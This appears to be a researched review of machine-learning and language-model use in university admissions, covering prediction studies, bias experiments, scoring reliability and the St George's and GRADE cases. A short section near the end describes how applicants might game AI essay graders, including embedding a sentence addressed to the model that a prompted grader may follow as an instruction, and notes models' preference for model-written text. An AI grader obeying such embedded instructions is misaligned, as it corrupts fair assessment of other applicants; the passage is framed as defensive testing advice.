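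Without sex and race, the model became clearly worse at predicting decisions. The share of minority applicants in its top tenth fell from 64.2% to 16.1%, while the share of women hardly changed. Adding all the texts raised the minority share only to 21.4%, and that rise could be due to chance. Of the texts, the extra essays improved prediction the most, perhaps because one of the optional questions invited applicants to write about their identity.

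The 64.2% figure doesn't describe the class that the university admitted, because it had accepted only 29% of the applicants in that top tenth. A model in which race raises the odds of admission will tend to move minority applicants up its ranking together, so a moderate preference by the committee can produce a very lopsided list. A university that admitted from the top of such a ranking would get a different class from the one its readers chose.

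Recommendation letters didn't improve prediction, but when the model wasn't given applicants' sex, they raised the share of women in the top tenth to 57.5%, compared with 46.8% in the model that was given it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model picked up the pronouns in the letters.

The fall in AUC from 0.884 to 0.809 measures how far the model moved from this committee's decisions. The study had no later records, so it could not test whether the new top tenth would have done worse at university. The committee also made its decisions under a policy that the university can no longer follow, and any university that trains a model on files from before June 2023 has the same problem.

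Text added little even when the model included applicants' sex and race. Essays and letters may matter more than this suggests, because word counts are a crude way to read an essay, and Lee and colleagues point out that a better language model might find more. Readers may also learn much the same things from the list of activities and honours as from the essay.

### Why accuracy figures can mislead

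Letters appeared to matter more at Fordham University in New York. In *A machine learning approach to graduate admissions*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) predicted decisions on 717 applications to two master's programmes in computing. Adding research assistants' ratings of the letters and software measurements of the letters' tone raised the best model's accuracy from 83% to 89%.

The other results imply that the programmes accepted nearly 90% of applicants, so a model that admitted everyone would have been about as accurate. The share of real rejections that the model caught is a more useful measure, and it rose from 71% to 82% with the letters. Even then, the faculty had admitted about half of the applicants the model would have rejected. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the model to prompt a second look, which seems sensible, and also mention automatic acceptance as a possible use.

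*Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening* (Keir, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used data with the opposite imbalance. The team trained a model on five years of interview decisions at the Zucker School of Medicine in New York State, covering 22,258 applicants. The model was right about 88% of the time on new cases, but the results imply that rejecting everyone would have been right about 83% of the time. Its AUC of 0.93 is better evidence that it had learned the school's preferences.

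In a trial on the 2020–21 applicants, the model handled the clear cases and passed 1,689 of about 6,100 files to people. The combined process was 96% accurate when measured against human decisions, so the files that people handled presumably counted as correct. If so, the model was about 94% accurate on the clear cases it handled itself.

One of the model's 20 inputs was the applicant's connection to the institution, such as a relative who worked there, and it was among the most influential. Keir and colleagues wanted to remove individual readers' biases while keeping the committee's shared values. That approach keeps a preference for employees' relatives, because the committee members share it.

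### Machine-read transcripts, letters and résumés

In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used later grades as their standard instead of admission decisions. They used 13,092 applications to an American master's programme in public policy to study how much the university would lose by ignoring the GRE, an admission test for graduate study. The outcome was the average grade in two compulsory first-semester courses, economics and statistics.

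They first predicted these grades from applicants' earlier grades and the standing of their previous university, with and without GRE scores. Then they simulated admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted grades. Finally, they repeated this with 396 more measures that language models had extracted from transcripts, letters, résumés and essays. Some of these measures were facts, such as the grade in a microeconomics course, and others were judgements against a rubric, such as how strongly a letter endorsed the applicant's quantitative skills.

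| Information used | Average grade without GRE | Average grade with GRE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades and university | 3.58 | 3.63 | 0.051 |
| The same plus 396 extracted measures | 3.62 | 3.64 | 0.028 |

The added value of test scores therefore fell by nearly half, to about 0.03 grade points. The extracted measures provided some of the same predictive information as the tests, but much of it may come from course grades on the transcripts, so the result doesn't show that essays or letters can replace a test.

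The difference was small even before the extra measures, although GRE scores nearly doubled the share of variation in grades that the model explained, from 18% to 35%. If predicted and actual grades follow a joint bell curve, the gain from a better prediction is

gain in average grade = σ × (ρ₁ − ρ₀) × φ(z) / p

Here σ is the standard deviation of grades, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the correlations between predicted and actual grades with and without the test. The share of applicants admitted is *p*, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. A correlation is the square root of the share of variation explained, so adding the test raised it only from 0.43 to 0.59. Most applicants were also far enough from the cut-off that a somewhat better prediction didn't change the decision.

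The last factor, φ(z) / p, is 1.4 when a university admits 20% of applicants and 2.1 when it admits 5%, so the same improvement matters more at more selective universities. The same is true of an essay score. A model that adds a little to prediction will improve few decisions, and a university should ask about those decisions before paying for the model.

Gaebler and colleagues also built a holistic score from 4 to 20, using the programme's own weights for academics, leadership, service and receptiveness. The applicants their model chose without GRE scores averaged 15.5, while those the committee admitted averaged 14.9. The comparison favours the model because it picked the applicants with the highest scores on that same scale, whereas the committee may have valued things the scale leaves out.

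### Applicants with no outcome

Only 2,159 of those 13,092 applicants attended the programme and received grades there. Gaebler and colleagues had to estimate the grades the others would have earned. Every university that tests a model against its own students' results lacks grades for the applicants who did not attend, and leaving them out can badly distort the findings.

Suppose that grades and letters are unrelated among all applicants, that each correlates at 0.5 with later performance, and that all three follow a bell curve. A university adds grades and letters together and admits the top 10%. Among the admitted students, grades and letters correlate at −0.71, because anyone who got in with weaker grades needed excellent letters. Each correlates with performance at only about 0.14. The university might conclude from these students' records that neither is worth reading, even though both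 helped it choose them well.

A weak link between essays and results among enrolled students is hard to interpret. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* compared admissions essays by 8,685 students with AI-written answers to the same questions. Students whose ideas were further from the AI's had slightly higher college grades, by 0.05 standard deviations for each standard deviation of distance. The link could be stronger among all applicants, depending on how much the essays had counted towards admission.

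Gaebler and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using nearly everything in the application to estimate the missing grades. Their results were similar when they used only enrolled students, and when they used only applicants with at least a 10% chance of being admitted and enrolling. This is reassuring about the GRE, but the estimates could still be wrong if the committee noticed something in rejected applicants' files that the extracted measures missed.

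Lira and colleagues had a better solution for graduation, because their records came from a national database and a student rejected by one college could still appear as a graduate of another. But these records can't show whether the student would have graduated from the college that rejected them. To find that out, a university would have to admit some borderline applicants by lottery and track whether they graduated.

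### Accuracy for different groups of writers

Few admissions studies have enough scored essays to compare accuracy across groups in detail, but research on school essays has many more. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained the language model XLNet on essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 and tested it on 10,356 other essays. The model's agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.864, compared with 0.745 between two human readers.

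They then compared students who had received the same score from people. The model scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys, and Black students 0.07 lower than white students. It scored students from poorer families and English learners each 0.10 lower than their classmates, but those differences weren't statistically significant. In each case, the model widened a gap already present in the human scores.

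Noise in the human scores can produce this pattern even if the model added no bias. Human scores are partly luck, so if one group writes better on average, its members who got a 4 are more likely to have been unlucky than members of the other group who got a 4. Suppose the groups' true averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations and the human scores have a reliability of 0.8. A perfect measure of quality would then show a gap of about 0.08 standard deviations between students with equal human scores. Kwako and Ormerod say that the model could be fairer than the readers, since the human scores may also be biased.

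Models that need no training on scored essays have a different weakness, which is that their agreement with human scorers can depend heavily on the prompt. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared three general language models with PEG, an older kind of system trained on large numbers of scored essays, using 541 essays by American third- and fourth-graders. With only the task and the rubric in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 had a weighted kappa of 0.30 with the human scores. Telling it to act as an experienced rater of children's writing and adding five scored examples raised this to 0.69. The same additions raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.46 to 0.72.

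Even with the best prompt, every system agreed less with people about English learners.

| System | Weighted kappa, English learners | Weighted kappa, other students |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Whether PEG or the language models are fairer to English learners depends on the measure, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either kind of system as the fairer one. PEG made larger errors on English learners' essays than on other students', and the language models didn't. But after adjusting for the human score, being an English learner still explained 1–2% of the variation in the language models' errors, while it explained no significant amount of the variation in PEG's.

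Strong writers from a small group may be at particular risk of being scored too low. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) found that models grading California science tests scored high-achieving English learners too low because the training data contained few examples of them. Adding artificial examples reduced the error about as much as adding real ones. This is a concern for selective universities, because they say they are looking for excellent applicants from unusual backgrounds but have few of them in their files.

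### From school essays to admissions essays

In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies of general language models. Most figures for agreement with human raters fell between 0.30 and 0.80, with extremes of −0.10 and 0.97. The studies differed too much for a meaningful average. Most used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so newer models may do better, but differences in prompts, rubrics and essay types also contributed to the spread. The full title of *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* likewise describes agreement as "specific to model, prompt and institution".

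School and course essays are an imperfect guide to admissions essays. In 55 of Li and colleagues' 65 studies, the task tested how well students could write in a language, and *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concerns coursework. Students in such studies answer a set question, often about a text they have just read, and trained raters apply a rubric made for that task. Applicants, by contrast, choose their own stories, revise them for weeks and may have help from a parent, a coach or an AI model. Admissions readers look for qualities such as perseverance, on which Lira and colleagues' officers barely agreed.

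School tests also include very weak essays, which are easy to tell from good ones and raise the agreement figures, whereas a selective university has to separate thousands of competent essays from one another. A kappa of 0.86 on school essays is therefore no reason to expect similar agreement in admissions.

### When copying a bias improves the score

Every test against readers or decisions treats the human judgement as correct, so a model scores higher if it reproduces the errors in that judgement. Suppose that two equally large groups of applicants are equally good, but readers mark one group down by half a standard deviation of true quality. Suppose also that random error makes up about half of the variation in readers' scores. A model that measured quality perfectly would correlate with the readers at 0.70 if it ignored the penalty and at 0.72 if it copied it.

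A university that chose between the two models by their agreement with the readers would pick the biased one. It would have no warning, because a difference of 0.02 is smaller than the uncertainty in most of these studies. Checking that the model is equally accurate for both groups wouldn't reveal the bias either, since within each group the two models rank applicants identically and correlate equally well with the readers.

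## Testing language models with invented and altered applications

Researchers can test a model for bias by changing one thing in an application, such as the applicant's name or fee waiver, and having the model score both versions. If one version scores higher across many applications, the change caused the difference. Because this method doesn't require knowing the right score, it can reveal a bias that human readers share, which comparing the model with those readers can't do. The same method can test a rubric's wording or a new version of the model. Researchers should also score some applications twice without changing them, because many models give the same text different scores.

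These experiments are weak evidence of how a model would score a real pool of applicants. Suppose a model adds half a point for a fee waiver but takes off a full point for informal wording, which is more common among applicants with waivers. An experiment that changed only the waiver would suggest that the model favours poorer applicants, although in practice it might score them lower. Invented applicants also lack anything the researchers didn't think to include.

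### Fee waivers and first-generation students

In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) generated 30,000 applicant profiles from published Common App and College Board statistics. Each profile listed grades, an SAT score, and the numbers of activities, leadership roles and awards. It also gave the type of high school, the ZIP code, and whether the applicant had a fee waiver or was the first in the family to attend college. The profiles did not include essays or letters. As in real data, richer applicants tended to have better test scores.

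Each prompt gave the model the role of an admissions committee member at one of 60 real American colleges. In the decision-only mode, the model could answer only "admit" or "reject". Four small open models from 2024 made 4.8 million decisions in this mode, half of them with the college's exact acceptance rate in the prompt. In another 240,000 prompts, the model had to explain its reasoning in up to five sentences before deciding.

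The profiles differed in several ways at once, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects. The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds of admission when the prompt didn't give the exact acceptance rate. The last column converts the combined effect of a fee waiver and first-generation status into steps between fifths of the academic ranking:

steps = ln(fee-waiver odds ratio × first-generation odds ratio) / ln(odds ratio for one academic fifth)

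| Model and mode | Fee waiver | First-generation | One academic fifth higher | Waiver and first-generation, in academic fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, decision only | 2.25 | 1.89 | 2.73 | 1.4 |
| Gemma, explained | 3.67 | 1.38 | 2.74 | 1.6 |
| Mistral, decision only | 2.04 | 5.75 | 2.94 | 2.3 |
| Mistral, explained | 1.70 | 3.54 | 1.58 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, decision only | 1.86 | 10.30 | 2.45 | 3.3 |
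| Qwen, explained | 2.10 | 7.22 | 2.08 | 3.7 |
| Llama, explained | 2.10 | 3.38 | 1.69 | 3.7 |

All the models favoured low-SES applicants over others with similar academic records. Qwen's preference was large enough to put an applicant from the second-lowest academic fifth who was first-generation and had a fee waiver ahead of an otherwise similar applicant from the top fifth. The true preferences may be slightly larger, because poorer applicants probably had somewhat weaker records than richer ones in the same fifth.

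Nghiem and colleagues write in their abstract that having models explain their decisions amplifies this preference, but their odds ratios are mixed. The first-generation effect shrank in all three models that can be compared, while the fee-waiver effect grew in two and shrank in one. Academic records also counted for less when Mistral and Qwen explained their decisions. The combined preference, measured in academic fifths, therefore grew in all three models, though only Mistral's grew by much.

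Other parts of the prompt also affected admission rates. Gemma admitted 74.2% of applicants to moderately selective colleges when the prompt gave only the general range of acceptance rates, and 33.3% when it gave the exact rate. Llama rejected nearly everyone in the decision-only mode, so the table omits that mode, but it admitted applicants at plausible rates when the prompt required reasons.

### Bias or attention to context

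A preference for low-SES applicants with equal records isn't necessarily a bias. Many admissions officers understand holistic review as judging what applicants achieved in light of the opportunities they had, and an SAT score of 1400 is more impressive from an applicant who had less help.

The models' explanations suggest they followed a cruder rule. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify 60,000 of these explanations. About two-thirds cited first-generation status as a reason for or against admission, or explicitly dismissed it. Only 11% did the same with the type of school, and 5% with the ZIP code. When the applicant's parents had been to college, about 46% counted this against the applicant. In the decision-only mode, the models slightly preferred applicants from richer ZIP codes and private schools. A reader who judges context would want to know what the school offered, but these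 models mostly reacted to two labels. However, the profiles contained little else about an applicant's circumstances.

The instability is a problem whether or not a university wants this preference. A university that wants it should decide how large it is, and adding "explain your reasoning" to the prompt shouldn't change that. A university that doesn't want it may test the model in one mode and underestimate the preference in another.

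### What explanations leave out

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 1,500 invented applications that included personal statements. The researchers used a language model to suggest, from a sample of the applications, features that might affect decisions, and to write paired versions that differed in one feature. They then counted the pairs in which the decision changed. If a model admits only the woman's version in 80 of 1,500 pairs and only the man's in 35, the shift towards women is three percentage points.

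Three models shifted towards women and four towards applicants from racial or ethnic minorities, by between 2.6 and 6.0 points. These figures include only influences that the models cited in no more than 30% of the explanations for changed decisions. An office that checked for bias by reading explanations would usually miss these influences. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had no such hidden influences in admissions, but it often discussed applicants' race and sex openly, so it was not necessarily neutral.

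The rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended feature, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed features for problems like this. The researchers also stopped some tests early when the evidence looked strong, which tends to exaggerate effects. Still, every hidden shift by race or sex that they found in admissions went in the same direction.

School names may also matter. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, had four models score candidates with identical credentials for admission, jobs, loans and other purposes. Candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points higher out of ten than those from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, while candidates' names had no clear effect. In a second experiment, the effect of prestige on graduate admissions alone was 0.16 points and could be due to chance. Publishing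 in *Nature* instead of an obscure journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits raised scores by 1.94 points. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that models reviewing research papers also favoured authors from prestigious institutions, sometimes in underlying scores when the final ratings looked neutral.

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two open models gave essays lower scores when the researchers made the phrasing informal or non-native but kept the content the same. Some of that penalty could be justified if the rubric covers writing quality, but not if it covers leadership.

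None of the admissions experiments above includes a model released in 2026. For newer models, the evidence comes mainly from school and examination essays.

### Changing the instructions or the model

*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, presented at a conference in April 2026, reports that GPT-4o's agreement with human scorers depended on how people used it. The model scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a detailed rubric, scored examples and human oversight, kappa was between 0.73 and 0.75. Without human oversight or context in the prompts, it fell to −0.05, about what chance would produce.

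Two things changed at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. If the people supervising the model corrected its scores, their corrections accounted for some of the original agreement. A university should therefore test the exact arrangement it plans to use, including any human supervision, because a good result with supervision is weak evidence of how the model performs alone.

Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning can affect which model is the harshest. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, repeatedly score Brazilian and American student essays. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the models' order from most lenient to harshest, but rewording the English one reversed the order of about a fifth of all pairs of models.

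The models differed widely in harshness. On 977 Brazilian essays scored out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 models' scores had correlations of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, so a university that compared only correlations would have judged the models similar. At Purdue University, Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, also found that three models' scores differed more on weak statements of purpose than on strong ones.

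A model's harshness matters if the university changes models during the season, but not if one model scores everybody and the university uses only the ranking. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score of the Brazilian essays by 133 points, equivalent to about one point on a scale from 1 to 9. Moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125 points. An admissions office may not be able to avoid such a change, since one of Sunkavalli's models became unavailable partway through the study.

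### Scoring the same text twice

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7, a typical default. The results imply that two runs of the same model on the Brazilian essays correlated at about 0.91 on average. That is far more consistent than human readers were in most admissions studies.

Luck can still affect who is admitted near a cut-off, even when two runs of a model correlate at 0.9. If a university ranks 1,000 applicants by one score and admits the top 100, two such runs will have only about 69 admitted applicants in common, assuming the scores are bivariate normal. The other 31 places depend on which run the university used. The problem could be worse at selective universities, because their applicants' essays probably vary less in quality than those in Sunkavalli's deliberately broad sample.

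Averages can also hide changes in individual scores. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), the most consistent model had an intraclass correlation of 0.992 for scores averaged across runs, but two single runs gave exactly the same score only 72% of the time. Consistency also depends on the task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three models judging chatbot answers gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61% of cases.

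Setting the temperature to zero removes much of this variation, and averaging several runs reduces it, although neither makes the scores more valid. Sunkavalli found that most models gave dependable scores from a single run, but on three of four American essay tasks, even the best model's scores were further from a trained human scorer's than a second human's were.

### Grant proposals as a comparison

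Language models can match human markers closely when a question has a right answer. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Code's marks for 20 handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 with a human marker's, but were 0.68 marks higher on average. University applications are more like research grant proposals, in which people argue for their own promise and expert reviewers often disagree.

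In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six open models score 2,267 recent British proposals. Confidentiality rules required the models to run offline in a secure system, which ruled out the largest ones. Google's Gemma 3 27B performed best, and the researchers averaged ten of its scores for each proposal, obtained with slightly different prompts.

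| Human scorers | Correlation between two people | Correlation between Gemma and one person |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Funding panel members | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Gemma came close to an ordinary reviewer, but the reviewers barely agreed with one another. If their errors are independent, one reviewer's scores would correlate with the average of a very large group at √0.24, or 0.49. By the same reasoning, Gemma's scores would correlate with that average at 0.19 / 0.49, or about 0.39, even after averaging ten runs.

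The gap was much wider for panel members, who had seen the outside reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own. Some of their agreement probably comes from this shared information. Gemma didn't have it, and saw only two sections of each proposal. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that models might replace one outside reviewer or help find the weakest proposals, but consider the correlations too low for models to replace the panel. The same caution seems right for admissions committees that discuss files after reading them.

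Gemma's scores were also higher than the reviewers' and closer together. In one funding round, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. A university that added together reader and model scores with these spreads would give the reader nearly three times as much influence as the model, perhaps without realising it.

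Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, ran a similar test on 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. The best model's scores correlated at 0.33 with the experts' average, only 56% of the correlation between reviewers. That model was given only titles and summaries, and adding the full proposals didn't help.

### When models agree with one another

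In the Swedish study, the models' scores also correlated more with one another (0.34 on average) than with the experts' scores (0.22). Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, found the same pattern in literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. Noise in human scores can explain part of the gap, because even a perfect model's scores would agree only loosely with inconsistent human scores.

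In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 Thai bar exam answers using the official scoring rules. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 among three leading models but only 0.36 among the examiners.

On ten of the answers, the two groups agreed equally well, with an alpha of 0.75. The gap came from the other five, all on one question. The rules didn't cover answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of ten, while the third gave them 1 or 2. Most of the models scored close to the first two, and none consistently scored like the third. Both interpretations were reasonable, but anyone who looked only at the models' scores would have thought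 it was clear how to grade these answers.

This could weaken a discrepancy rule. If a university replaces both readers with AI, the two scores may seldom differ enough to send a file to a person. Files on which people would disagree could then be scored without discussion, and the office would take the high agreement as a sign of quality.

### A taste for model-written prose

Models also seem to prefer text written by models. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), models screening job candidates preferred résumés they had written to those written by humans, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the content. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text over that of other models. If this holds for essays, a university can't solve the problem by grading with a different model from the one its applicants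 use.

It is harder to show that this preference is a bias in essay scoring, because model-written essays are often better by the rubric's standards. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three human readers scored 30 Korean essays and also preferred the models' work. For example, they gave the model essays an average of 4.97 out of 5 for keeping to the topic, and the students' essays 3.67.

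In the study by Isley and colleagues, a language model gave higher marks to essays written after ChatGPT's release. These marks may likewise be mostly a fair assessment of cleaner prose, since scores for qualities such as voice and leadership rose less.

A university could test whether its AI reader scores AI-written essays higher because they are better or because it favors their style. It would have a model rewrite essays from before ChatGPT without adding any facts, then have its human readers and its AI reader score both versions, unlabeled. If the AI reader raised its scores for the rewritten essays more than the human readers did, this would be evidence of a preference that the human readers don't share.

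### Writing for the software

Applicants who know that software will read their essays may tailor their writing to it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews evidence that model graders tend to favour longer answers and more predictable wording. An applicant could therefore pad an essay, use more formal vocabulary or repeat terms likely to be in the rubric. Word limits restrict only the padding.

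If a university uses a widely available model, applicants can also ask that model to score a draft, then revise it and try again until the score stops rising. They won't have the university's exact prompt, but many colleges describe on their websites the qualities they want. Paid consultants could do this for many clients and learn which changes raise scores.

A prompted model receives the university's instructions and the applicant's essay together as text, so it may treat a passage addressed to it in the essay as an instruction instead of something to score. A model trained on ratings that only outputs a number doesn't follow such instructions, though unusual wording can still make its scores less accurate.

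An admissions office can test for these weaknesses before applicants find them. It can take old essays, add padding, ornate vocabulary or a sentence addressed to the software, and see whether the scores rise.

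## Two systems that were withdrawn, at St George's and the University of Texas

The test of changing one detail in an application and scoring it again is much older than language models. In late 1986 a lecturer tried it on the program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to decide whom to interview, and the result led to an official inquiry. The University of Texas used a system called GRADE for PhD admissions in computer science from 2013 to early 2020, and apparently nobody tested it this way. Both systems used past admissions decisions as their standard.

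### A program built to match the selectors

In the 1980s, St George's had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of them. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, wanted to save the selectors work and make their decisions more consistent. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in *A blot on the profession* that Franglen wrote his program after a careful analysis of how the selectors chose. By 1979, after some adjustment, the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selectors' gradings, and by 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

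The national application form didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from applicants' surnames and birthplaces. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports a penalty of up to 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three points for being a woman. These points were probably added to the score, not deducted as it says, because a high score was bad. Collier, the lecturer who tested the program, recalls in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (2020) that the same applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties combined, and it changed the outcome from an interview to a rejection.

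The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race discrimination law, investigated and published its findings in 1988. According to Lowry and Macpherson, as many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their race or sex. Younge's *Figure it out* (1995) reports up to 60 non-white applicants in one year. The total over the program's life is therefore uncertain.

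About 70% of the people St George's interviewed got an offer, so it made roughly 350 offers to fill its 150 places. At those rates, 60 more interviews would have led to about 42 offers and 18 students. After the inquiry, the school offered places to three people it had rejected.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program "was not introducing new bias" but reflecting the selectors' own. They are probably right about where the bias came from, but the program's close match with the selectors doesn't show that the two were equally biased. IEEE Spectrum describes the figure as agreement on 90–95% of applicants. If so, the program and the selectors still disagreed on 100 to 200 of every 2,000, more than the 60 who may have lost interviews. The program could have treated women and non-white applicants considerably worse than the selectors did, or somewhat better, with the same level of agreement.

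### Why the bias stayed hidden

The share of St George's students with non-European names shows little about the program's effects. It was about 12%, higher than at neighbouring schools such as Westminster Medical School, where it was 5%. But these figures came from lists of students who took their final exams between 1982 and 1984. On a five-year course, those students would have started before the program took over the initial selection.

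Later figures were also misleading, because applicants whom the program had turned down could still get in without an interview offer if their grades were good enough. This made the student body look as if nothing was wrong. Younge reports that 37% of the school's non-white entrants, compared with 11% of white entrants, came through clearing, the round in which British universities fill leftover places after exam results come out.

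William Evans, a junior administrator at the school, warned his manager in 1984 that the program discriminated. According to an internal memo that Collier quotes, the manager wanted the matter kept quiet "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review in which staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the effect would be marginal.

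The school told the Commission that it did not know the program took race into account, and that nobody had raised this when the school reviewed the program. Evans's warning makes this hard to believe of the school as a whole, but it may be true of many selectors, since the Commission criticised staff for not knowing what the program contained or, if they did know, for not reporting it.

### How writing the rule down exposed it

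Collier had written to the dean several times to ask how the school selected students, but had not received a proper answer. One day he passed an open office door and saw Evans entering applications, with questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to change only those two answers. The next day, he and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the result to the Commission.

Nobody could have run this test on the selectors. They couldn't have reread a familiar application as if the surname were different, and they might not have known how much the name had influenced them. In Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks's *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain* (1993), John Wrench points out that statistics may show that a group is underrepresented, but can rarely prove that the decision-makers' prejudice is the cause. He gives St George's as an exception. The selectors had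 probably favoured white men for years, but nobody could prove it until Franglen had copied their habits into a program.

Although the rule was written down, it was in use for about four years before it was exposed. The people who could see it had either approved it or failed to get anyone to act. The test was easy because the program had separate entries for race and sex. If a model infers them from a school's name or the wording of a letter, there is no single entry to change.

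The Commission recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what is in any program they use, and that no one have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted the national application form to ask about ethnic origin. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that minorities would have to identify themselves to be protected, but without this information nobody could compare a school's accepted students with its applicants.

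The form first included the question in 1990. That year, universities accepted 53.5% of white applicants and 26.7% of Black applicants, according to a chapter by Paul Taylor in the same collection. Differences between ethnic groups remained among applicants with the same qualifications. People made most of these decisions, and the figures couldn't show which of them, if any, had discriminated. St George's scrapped its program after the Commission's report, but scrapping it would not by itself have changed the preferences of the selectors it imitated.

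### How GRADE divided up the reading

At Texas, software chose the weights. Waters and Miikkulainen trained GRADE by finding the weights *w* that made the following total as small as possible:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here *y* is +1 if the committee admitted an applicant and −1 if it rejected them. The first part grows when the model predicts past decisions badly. The second part grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how much this part counts. A feature that improves the predictions too little therefore gets a weight of exactly zero. GRADE kept only 58 of its 427 features, which made it fairly easy to inspect.

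Undergraduate grades and the historical admission rate for the applicant's last university were among the most important factors. An average of B+ or lower made admission very unlikely, as did a score below the 80th percentile on the quantitative part of the GRE. A high verbal score helped only applicants who also had a high quantitative score. Words such as "best", "award" and "research" in recommendation letters predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection.

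In 2013 GRADE scored 588 new applications, and the score decided how much of a reader's time each one would get.

| GRADE score | Prediction | Applications | Reading required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | Likely admit | 27 | Quick check |
| Above 3.83, up to 4.4 | Possible admit | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | Likely reject | 413 | Quick check |

A full review took about 20 minutes, and a check took about a fifth of that. In a check, the reader saw GRADE's score and looked for information the model didn't use, such as publications, awards and the reputation of the letter writers. Readers who agreed with the score didn't have to enter their own, but those who disagreed had to do a full review.

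The committee then reviewed 103 applications a second time, either because they were near the cut-off for their research area or because a reader had disagreed significantly with the model. It settled the final list at a meeting.

### Savings and accuracy

Waters and Miikkulainen report that GRADE reduced full reviews per applicant by 71% compared with 2011. They estimate that it cut reading time by at least 74%, to 145 hours from the 549 that the old process would have needed.

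These figures leave out 150 extra reviews that committee members did against the chair's instructions. If those took 20 minutes each, the savings fall to about 58% of reviews and 64% of time. The 549 hours are also based on readers' estimate that GRADE's ranking and comments made reviewing about 25% faster, so a full review without them is counted as taking longer. Without that adjustment, the time saved falls further, to about 53%. This is still a lot for a committee of nine, but "at least 74%" overstates the time saved that year.

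GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly. The committee admitted only 92 applicants, so a model that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. GRADE got only 16 more decisions right than that model would have, and Waters and Miikkulainen themselves call the accuracy figure not very meaningful.

GRADE's developers put more weight on its ability to find clear rejections. It could identify about half of the rejected applicants, roughly 250 people, with almost no mistakes. But the department gave only a quick check to all 413 applications in the "likely reject" group. For the 160 or so beyond those 250, it relied much more on readers to notice when the model was wrong.

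### What happened to rejected applicants

The 2013 results can't show how many good applicants GRADE missed, because the readers had seen its scores before making the decisions used to measure its accuracy. If the model underrated someone and a reader agreed after a four-minute review, the low score counted as a correct prediction. Waters and Miikkulainen also didn't follow rejected applicants to see how they did elsewhere.

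The 2012 trial was a better test, because every application got one full review from a reader who couldn't see GRADE's output. But if that reader and GRADE both favoured rejection, nobody read the application again, whereas before GRADE at least two people had read every file. Readers often disagree, so a second reader might have favoured some of these applicants.

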